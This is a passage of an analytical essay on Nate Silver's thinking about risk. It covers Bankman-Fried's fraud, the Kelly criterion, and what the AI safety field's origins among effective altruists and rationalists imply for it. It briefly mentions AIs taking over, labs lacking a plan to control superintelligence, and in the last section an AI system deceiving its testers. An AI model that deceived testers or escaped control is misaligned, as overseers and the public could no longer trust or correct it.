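He also gave too little attention to his own question about the odds. If the true chance of winning were 49 percent instead of 51, ten rounds would reduce the expected number of Earths to 0.82. Few people know the odds of a crypto investment to within two percentage points.

### Risk of ruin and the Kelly criterion

Gamblers call the chance of a loss they can't recover from the "risk of ruin". Silver told Wiblin that it is rational to maximise expected return while keeping this risk very low. For example, Musk could pay about $50 billion for Twitter with little danger of going broke, even if it was a poor purchase. Bankman-Fried consistently told Silver that people who don't risk destroying themselves aren't maximising expected value. In his review of *On the Edge*, the actuary Jim Lynch complains that such bettors constantly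 talk about expected value but ignore the probability of ruin.

The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to stake on a bet. If the bet pays even money and the chance of winning is *p*, the formula prescribes staking a share of the bettor's wealth equal to 2*p* − 1. With a 51 percent chance of winning, someone with $1,000 stakes 2 percent, or $20, and then 2 percent of whatever they have at each later bet. The formula gives the share *f* that maximizes the average growth rate, *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). As *f* approaches 1, the second term falls toward minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet that could lose.

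The table gives the results of 1,000 even-money bets, each with a 51 percent chance of winning, as multiples of starting wealth. The median is the middle bettor's result.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (Kelly) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 percent | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 percent | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 100 percent | about 400 million | 0 |

Someone who stakes 10 percent of their money on a favourable bet each time finishes with more than seven times their starting money on average. But a few enormous winners pull up that average, and the median bettor loses 95 percent of their money.

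Whether to care about the average or the median depends largely on whether an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. Kelly betting is best for someone who values every doubling equally, so that going from $1 billion to $2 billion is as good as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. For someone who values every dollar equally, the average matters and Kelly is much too cautious. According to Silver, Bankman-Fried valued the second $100 billion as much as the first, either because he planned to give it all away or because his ambitions were so large. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and "maybe least successful", which is roughly what the bottom row of the table would produce.

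This reasoning can work for a small donor. A person who gives $20,000 for malaria nets instead of $10,000 buys about twice as many nets. But Bankman-Fried was supplying a large share of a movement's money. Wiblin pointed out that in niche causes such as AI risk, a billion dollars would pay for many of the things a donor cares about, and a donor with $10 billion would struggle to find anything else to fund. Bankman-Fried had partly conceded this to Cowen. He thought he could see ways to spend billions a year very effectively, but he also said the movement needed new ones before it could absorb the money that was coming.

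A utilitarian can therefore be risk-neutral about welfare without being risk-neutral about dollars. This difference doesn't arise in Cowen's game, because the prize is a second Earth and nobody has to find a good use for it. FTX's gains were in money, so Bankman-Fried's case for risking all of it was weak even by his own moral standards.

The Kelly criterion and Silver's rule about ruin also concern the bettor's own money, and even a cautious bettor can do great harm by staking other people's. FTX's customers had not agreed to bet, and Wiblin noted that they bore the losses but had no share in the gains. Dave Karpf, who reviewed the book for *Foreign Policy*, says it lacks any notion of systemic risk.

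### Why he did it

Silver mainly blames Bankman-Fried's failure on bad calculation. He told Fortune that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" and couldn't recognise that Bitcoin might fall. He told Wiblin that Bankman-Fried was bad at maximising expected value, so his failure shouldn't discredit the concept.

Four or five months before the trial, Silver asked Bankman-Fried what he would do if prosecutors offered him a plea deal with a two-year sentence. He answered, "I'd have to think about it." If a conviction meant 25 years and he cared only about minimizing his time in prison, refusing would make sense only if his chance of conviction was below 8 percent. The deal was hypothetical, though, and he hesitated rather than refused. He may also have cared about not admitting guilt.

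Bankman-Fried did choose to testify. A crypto lawyer told Silver that the government had him "dead to rights" and that taking the stand would only anger the judge and jury. Silver guesses that it added 10 or 15 years to the sentence. If it added ten, and conviction was otherwise certain, testifying would have needed a 40 percent chance of acquittal to leave his expected prison time unchanged. Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the stand, but nobody knows what sentence he would have given if Bankman-Fried hadn't testified. Both decisions are good evidence that Bankman-Fried judged risks badly when he was in trouble, but they came after the fraud, so they are weaker evidence about why he took the money.

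Bad calculation can't explain why Bankman-Fried lied. An honest trader who is wrong about Bitcoin loses his own money and whatever others knowingly lent him. Bankman-Fried falsified records and spent customers' funds on real estate and political contributions as well as investments. Wiblin suggested that the problem may have been Bankman-Fried's values, because stealing from customers ought to weigh heavily against a plan in any calculation. This explanation fits the court's findings best, and it doesn't assume that he applied utilitarianism correctly. Utilitarians also have to count the customers' losses and the damage to every cause that depended on Bankman-Fried's reputation.

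Silver raised a third possibility, that Bankman-Fried had an urge to destroy himself. Citing Mac Aulay's story about prison, he suggested that someone who feels no pleasure may become detached from the consequences of his decisions. He also wondered whether Bankman-Fried, who says he is on the autism spectrum, had adopted a public persona and then forgotten that it was one. Silver called the second idea speculative and said one would have to ask Bankman-Fried's parents. The first is speculative too, and a self-diagnosis reported by a former colleague is weak evidence for either. AOL's *Meet the next New World Order*, a review of the book, criticizes the "amateur psychologising" in the chapter on whether everyone in the River is on the spectrum. Bankman-Fried's appeal and pardon application suggest that he does mind prison, although he may have realized this only after he was imprisoned.

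The last explanation is tilt, poker players' word for playing emotionally in a way that lowers expected value. Silver thinks winning can be just as dangerous as losing, the more familiar cause, which can make players chase losses or become too timid. He estimates that the best player in the world has about one chance in 1,000 of winning a World Series of Poker event with 10,000 entrants. That is ten times the average player's chance, but the winner still needs a great deal of luck and may not notice it. Similarly, about one player in 840 would survive ten rounds of Cowen's game, and that player would have 1,024 Earths and a strong feeling of being good at the game.

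Tilt probably explains some of Bankman-Fried's later behaviour. Covering Alameda's losses with deposits looks like chasing losses, and so does imagining that a bankrupt exchange might reopen. But Mac Aulay and the others left Alameda before FTX had made him famous, so his success can't have caused the behaviour that drove them away. More likely, he already cared too little about ruin and about other people's consent, and success gave him more money to risk and fewer people willing to stop him.

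### What effective altruists should have known

Silver thinks the movement has to "update significantly" because of Bankman-Fried, meaning that its members should change their beliefs about themselves rather than treat him as bad luck. According to Silver, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and influential rationalist blogger, instead asked who could have known that Bankman-Fried would be a once-in-a-generation fraud.

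Silver answers that people who specialise in assessing risks should also assess risks to their own movement. He adds that the warning signs concerned how Bankman-Fried ran his companies, not some secret vice unrelated to his work. His former colleagues at Alameda were unhappy, and he had said in public that he would keep taking bets that risked the whole world. Silver wouldn't have wanted someone who talked like that to be a major funder.

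Wiblin had heard the same remark and dismissed it as "philosopher talk". People in philosophy seminars often defend alarming conclusions they would never act on, and he assumed Bankman-Fried only meant people should take somewhat more risk. This was a reasonable inference from the remark alone. Silver could tell Bankman-Fried was serious partly because Bankman-Fried had told him similar things in several private conversations. Silver was also writing after the collapse, when it was much easier to tell which signs had mattered. Sequoia and FTX's other investors missed the fraud too.

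The response of effective altruism's leaders to the departures from Alameda is harder to excuse. The community was small, so they were better placed than a celebrity endorser to ask why so many of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues had left. Habryka's phrase "trust bubble" is useful here. If each person trusts a donor because everyone else does, ten endorsements may provide no more information than one, and the doubts of someone who has worked with him should count for more than all of them.

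Alexander could still be right that nobody could have predicted the fraud. Suppose that 1 percent of very rich crypto donors are committing a major fraud, and that warning signs like these are five times as common among the guilty as among the honest. Someone who noticed the signs should have put the chance that Bankman-Fried was guilty at about 5 percent. He would still very likely have been honest, and accusing him would have been unfair. But a 5 percent chance that the movement's largest funder was a criminal was high enough to justify asking for audited accounts, waiting for his pledged money to arrive before spending it, and not presenting him as a model. The risk of a fall in crypto prices was itself a reason for some of these precautions, since it could have bankrupted him even if he was honest.

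Silver's demand for an update is therefore strongest on how the movement vets donors and how much it depends on any one of them. It is weaker as a judgment on the character of effective altruists or of people in the River generally. Mowshowitz worries that the book makes Bankman-Fried seem more central to both groups than he was. Bankman-Fried was central to effective altruism's finances, but that doesn't make him typical of its members, most of whom have never been in a position to steal customers' deposits.

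## What the framework implies about who makes up AI safety

Bankman-Fried's fraud was unusual, but like many effective altruists, he said he cared about the risks from advanced AI. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from causing serious harm, grew up largely among effective altruists and rationalists. If Silver is right about how those two groups think, the field may have inherited their blind spots. He has said that he worries about this, though his full argument is scattered across separate remarks.

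### The argument from shared networks

Written out, it goes like this:

1. The people who build advanced AI and the people who warn about it come largely from the same small networks.
2. People in these networks share habits of thought, such as decoupling and reasoning by expected value.
3. People who think alike make the same mistakes, and they overlook them in one another's work.
4. So AI safety needs people from outside.

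Silver himself makes the claim about shared habits, which are most of what he means by the River. He also called for outsiders, telling Wiblin on 80,000 Hours that he would probably give more to AI work than effective altruists do, but that he worried about groupthink and would want more varied teams. The rest is inference, since Silver traced effective altruism and rationalism to a few small circles but didn't say that most AI engineers came from them too.

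Some people who warn about AI are also building it. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". According to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and puts the odds of human extinction above 10 percent.

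The overlap is less complete at OpenAI. Jasmine Sun, a journalist, says in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026), a published conversation with Silver, that Anthropic's staff are the sort of people one meets at the Manifest conference. OpenAI's staff remind her of ordinary startup employees, and the company hired many product managers from Meta. These are impressions from someone who knows both groups socially, but they suggest that the people building AI come from at least two communities.

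Silver's best account of how shared errors arise comes from prediction markets. During the 2024 Democratic convention, a rumour spread that there would be a surprise guest, and traders settled on Beyoncé. People posted the rising odds as if they were news, which pushed the odds higher, to 96 or 97 percent. Her representatives then said she wasn't in the city. Silver's explanation was that everyone thought everyone else knew something.

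The same thing can happen with reviewers. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 30 percent of the time. If they miss it independently, the chance that all ten do is about six in a million. If they think exactly alike, the chance is still 30 percent, and adding an eleventh reviewer like them doesn't help. Adding an outsider who misses such flaws 60 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 18 percent. So an outsider who is much worse at finding these flaws can still be a more useful addition than another similar reviewer, provided the others listen.

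In AI safety, the most likely shared error is the belief in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. In his introduction to Naam's sceptical guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith says that belief in such a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people. In his later post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on it, and he doubts that it is the right subject. Such broad agreement may reflect good evidence, but if the belief is wrong, the people who build AI and the people who check them will probably both be wrong.

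Silver said that films like *Contact* and *Arrival* always have an anthropologist or a linguist to make sense of the aliens, and he wondered whether AI needs more people like that. He also wanted more religious believers involved, because he thought there was some stigma against them in effective altruism and because AI raises questions about consciousness. As a more serious precedent, he cited COVID, when public health experts made policy without consulting enough economists. Wiblin thought the shortage of outsiders was slowly easing as worries about AI became more mainstream.

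### Silver's estimates

Silver has adopted the community's habit of stating a p(doom), a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. His was 2 to 20 percent in 2024. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin cited that range from Silver's book, and Silver didn't dispute it. Such figures depend partly on what people count as doom. Silver noted that some include futures in which humans survive but AIs and a few chief executives make nearly all the decisions.

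Silver's reason for trusting the more worried experts fits badly with his fear of groupthink. Wiblin recalled a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.2 percent, while AI experts put it at about 2 percent. Silver sided with the experts because he thought they knew about AI and also knew enough rationalism to correct for the usual biases.

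But the superforecasters were the outsiders in that tournament, and Silver discounted them. Wiblin pointed out that some experts may have gone into AI because they were already worried about it, which would make their agreement less informative. Silver can discount outsiders' forecasts and still want outsiders involved if he wants them to raise possibilities that insiders have overlooked. That role would suit anthropologists, who have no special skill at estimating the odds of extinction.

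In 2025, Silver estimated how much AI will change in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI would astonish everyone fairly soon, and a 25 percent chance that it would do so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50 percent to AI being more important than the internet but leaving human dynamics fundamentally the same. If he still held his earlier range for the chance of doom, and if doom could happen only in the first two scenarios, then his chance of doom given that one of them occurred was 4 to 40 percent.

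In July 2025, Silver told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that his earlier estimate of at least 10 to 15 years before AI matched human superforecasters was "probably about right", while Cowen expected it to take one to two years. Silver argued that forecasting deals with a changing world, unlike a mathematics contest, and that language models were still very bad at poker. Cowen replied that human superforecasters are disciplined but not geniuses, and he suspected that GPT-5 could match them if five of them wrote it a five-page prompt.

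### Altman and Bankman-Fried

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is comparable to Bankman-Fried because he also defends an enormous gamble by its expected value. Silver interviewed him in mid-2022, before ChatGPT made him famous. Silver recounted on 80,000 Hours that Altman accepted AI might be catastrophic for civilisation but thought it was worth the risk because it would end global poverty and extend human lives.

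Bankman-Fried was prepared to accept a coin flip in Cowen's double-or-nothing game. Silver doubted that Altman would, though one of Silver's sources thought Altman might accept 90–10 odds. Silver also recalled Altman saying that he valued his friends and family far more than strangers. No strict utilitarian would say that, and Silver trusted Altman more because of it.

Wiblin replied that better odds wouldn't make the two cases very different, since both men would still be gambling with other people's wellbeing. He saw two larger differences. Bankman-Fried told customers that their money was safe, while Altman has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so governments can step in if they disagree with him. And FTX's customers bore the losses but had no share in the gains, while almost everyone would benefit if AI went well, especially the poorest.

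Altman's candour counts in his favour, but it protects people only if they can act on the warning. An FTX customer who learned the truth in time could have withdrawn their money, but nobody can opt out of living with dangerous AI. Wiblin himself made a similar point later in the interview, saying that American voters and some Chinese officials have a little influence over how much risk the AI companies take, but people in Nigeria have none. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

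Sun has heard people in San Francisco defend the gamble. They accept perhaps a 20 percent chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 50 percent chance that everyone lives forever, and they would "roll the dice a few times". Three rolls leave a 51 percent chance of survival, the same as one round of Cowen's game. Sun told Silver that most people wouldn't take the bet and that nobody is asking them. People she spoke to also doubted that they would share in the benefits. When she mentioned cures for disease, they asked whether Peter Thiel would keep them for himself.

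Silver thought that the engineers who build the models might matter more than Altman, because they can leave. Coxon did leave, but Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported him, said competitive pressure keeps worried people building. Bankman-Fried could not use that excuse, because nobody else would have spent his customers' deposits if he had not.

### Riverians who want to stop AI

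Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are hard to place in either Silver's River or his Village. Soares was a guest on *Risky Business*, the podcast Silver hosts with the writer Maria Konnikova. The page for the episode, *Society Is Betting on AI and the Outcomes Aren't Looking Good*, reports that he wants "a complete stop" to AI development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is also hard to place. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

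These men use the River's methods. They forecast explicitly, follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion and don't mind sounding strange. But they conclude that the risk should be avoided, which is what Silver expects of the Village.

Two Riverians with the same method, values and appetite for risk can reach opposite conclusions about whether to build AI if they estimate the chance of doom differently. Suppose both think that extinction would be ten times as bad as success would be good. If the chance of doom is 2 percent, building AI is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 10, or 0.78, in units of one success. If it is 20 percent, building AI is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 10, or −1.2. The value becomes negative at about 9 percent, well inside Silver's own range. Someone who also counts the lives of future generations might think extinction thousands of times as bad, and would refuse to build AI even at 2 percent.

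Good gamblers also refuse bad bets. Silver told Cowen that in poker "you're folding most of the time", and the rule about risk of ruin forbids staking everything on one hand. So Soares and Christiano can stay in the River, but only if membership depends on method. But Silver classified his astronaut and his explorer by their appetite for risk, since he conceded that they weren't quantitative. He seems to use whichever test keeps a person he admires out of the Village.

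The economist Brad DeLong objects that the River is just everything that is "Not-The-Village", rather than a real group. That goes too far, because poker players and traders do have a good deal in common. But the objection is fair when the River is used to predict someone's views on AI, since people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it would both belong. The argument for outsiders doesn't need the River, though, only the small networks of people who know one another and read the same things.

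### From "selfish" to "insane"

In 2024, Silver told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it would be selfish for people in rich countries to stop AI development for decades. If everyone lived as well as Norwegians, he said, it might be reasonable to focus on preserving what people have, but most of the world is nowhere near that. He objected less to short pauses.

His argument depended on being able to stop later. He imagined a button that would end AI development permanently, and said it was key that people would get another chance to press it in ten years. They would then lose little by waiting, because they could learn more and still stop. He also thought progress had slowed and a fast takeoff had become less likely. If AI might get out of control before the ten years are up, the second chance is worth much less, and the case for waiting is weaker even for someone who cares just as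 much about the world's poor.

By 2026 Silver was writing about AI with more alarm. *The Singularity won't be gentle* predicted "profound and unpredictable political impacts", though a commenter at Silver Bulletin complained that he hadn't said what they would be. He said more about politics in the August conversation with Sun. In his view, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, gave the subject too little attention. He pointed out that the American and French revolutions accompanied the Industrial Revolution, and said that if AI replaced most human labour quickly, politics could not continue as normal. He thought that either there would be upheaval or the forecast was wrong, and he didn't know which.

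Silver was by then a heavy user of AI. In his written introduction to the conversation, he estimated that he had spent about 700 hours on his forecasting models since March, with Claude and ChatGPT as coding assistants. He liked being able to fix a problem at two in the morning and get to bed sooner. But he rejected what he called the companies' "90-10 gamble", and said he didn't even want the utopia on offer, in which no one has to work.

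On 24 November he published *AI is moving way too fast*. In a passage he shared that day, Silver (2026) called the situation "increasingly unhinged" and wrote that it seemed insane to him for OpenAI, Anthropic and others to race toward superintelligence when they "don't really have a confident plan to control it". The passage doesn't call for a halt or give a new p(doom), and someone who thinks doom unlikely could agree with all of it. But it differs greatly from his view in 2024, when he was more worried about rich Westerners denying others the advantages they already had.

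### Public opinion and the field itself

Many Americans now share some of his unease, though their objections often differ from his. About 70 percent oppose data centres in their communities, and Sun told Silver that the opposition is fairly bipartisan.

Silver told Sun that issue polls deserve more suspicion than election polls, because no result ever comes in to check them and people without strong feelings give the answer they think sounds smart. He thought public feeling about AI was only weakly negative and still forming. Sun's reporting in Wisconsin and Michigan also suggests that people can oppose a data centre because they fear a powerful company rather than AI itself. The opponents she met rarely mentioned the technology unless she asked. They were angry at local officials who had signed secret agreements with large companies. In Saline, Michigan, the township board voted 4–1 against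 a data centre but accepted it after the developer sued.

Coxon's resignation drew much more attention to the second fear. Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad responded by calling for new safety rules. Soares and Yudkowsky's book has also found readers well outside the field. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) list admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon.

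Sun interviewed Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Democrat, in Michigan and was surprised by how much he worried about existential risk, a concern she associated more with San Francisco than with the left. His staff gave her half an hour with him because he wanted to discuss AI policy and the reporters at his rallies weren't interested.

Most voters don't seem to give AI much priority either. Sun told Silver that few people rank it among their five most important issues, unless someone plans to build a data centre nearby. She expected AI to matter in national politics mainly by adding to existing anger about electricity bills and corruption.

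AI safety therefore has sympathisers well outside its old circles, but a politician who calls for new rules doesn't run experiments on models or decide which research gets a grant. The evidence on who does that work is thin, but it points to the old networks. Speaking to Wiblin, Silver named only two major funders of effective altruism: Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* (2026) that people now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. By late 2026, the premise that AI safety has a narrow base was no longer true of its sympathisers, but it was probably still right about jobs and grants.

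### Rejecting AI safety because of its origins

Some critics think the field's origins are reason enough to reject it. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a world in which drones are hitting passenger jets, but aviation experts have lost their jobs to "Drone Safety Researchers", who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The researchers live in the same group houses as the drone companies' employees, read the same websites and go to the same parties.

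The joke reflects complaints that people who share houses with AI developers can't regulate them independently, and that their interest in extinction draws money and attention away from scams, job losses and other harms that are already happening. Greenwood adds that the AI companies may welcome talk of doom if it leads to rules they help write.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the same cluster of AI workers, safety researchers, rationalists and effective altruists, and the same belief in imminent superintelligence. He argues that it would be wrong, though appealing, to dismiss them as charlatans, partly because pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records take the belief seriously. Such a dismissal would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. For example, whether an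 AI system can deceive its testers doesn't depend on the testers' social circle.

Greenwood's comparison also doesn't fully apply to superintelligence. Aviation experts could study years of accidents before anyone flew a consumer drone, but no one can study past superintelligences. Experts outside the AI world do have experience with scams and job losses, and ignoring them would be a mistake.

Where a view came from does matter when people have to rely on someone's word. Most voters and legislators can't check a technical claim about AI themselves, so they need to know whether ten worried researchers reached their views separately or by talking to each other. They also need to know who gains from a proposed rule. Greenwood's complaint about independence therefore still holds after Williams's reply, but as an argument about appointments, since even a government that takes the danger seriously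 has good reason to hire inspectors who don't live with the people they inspect.
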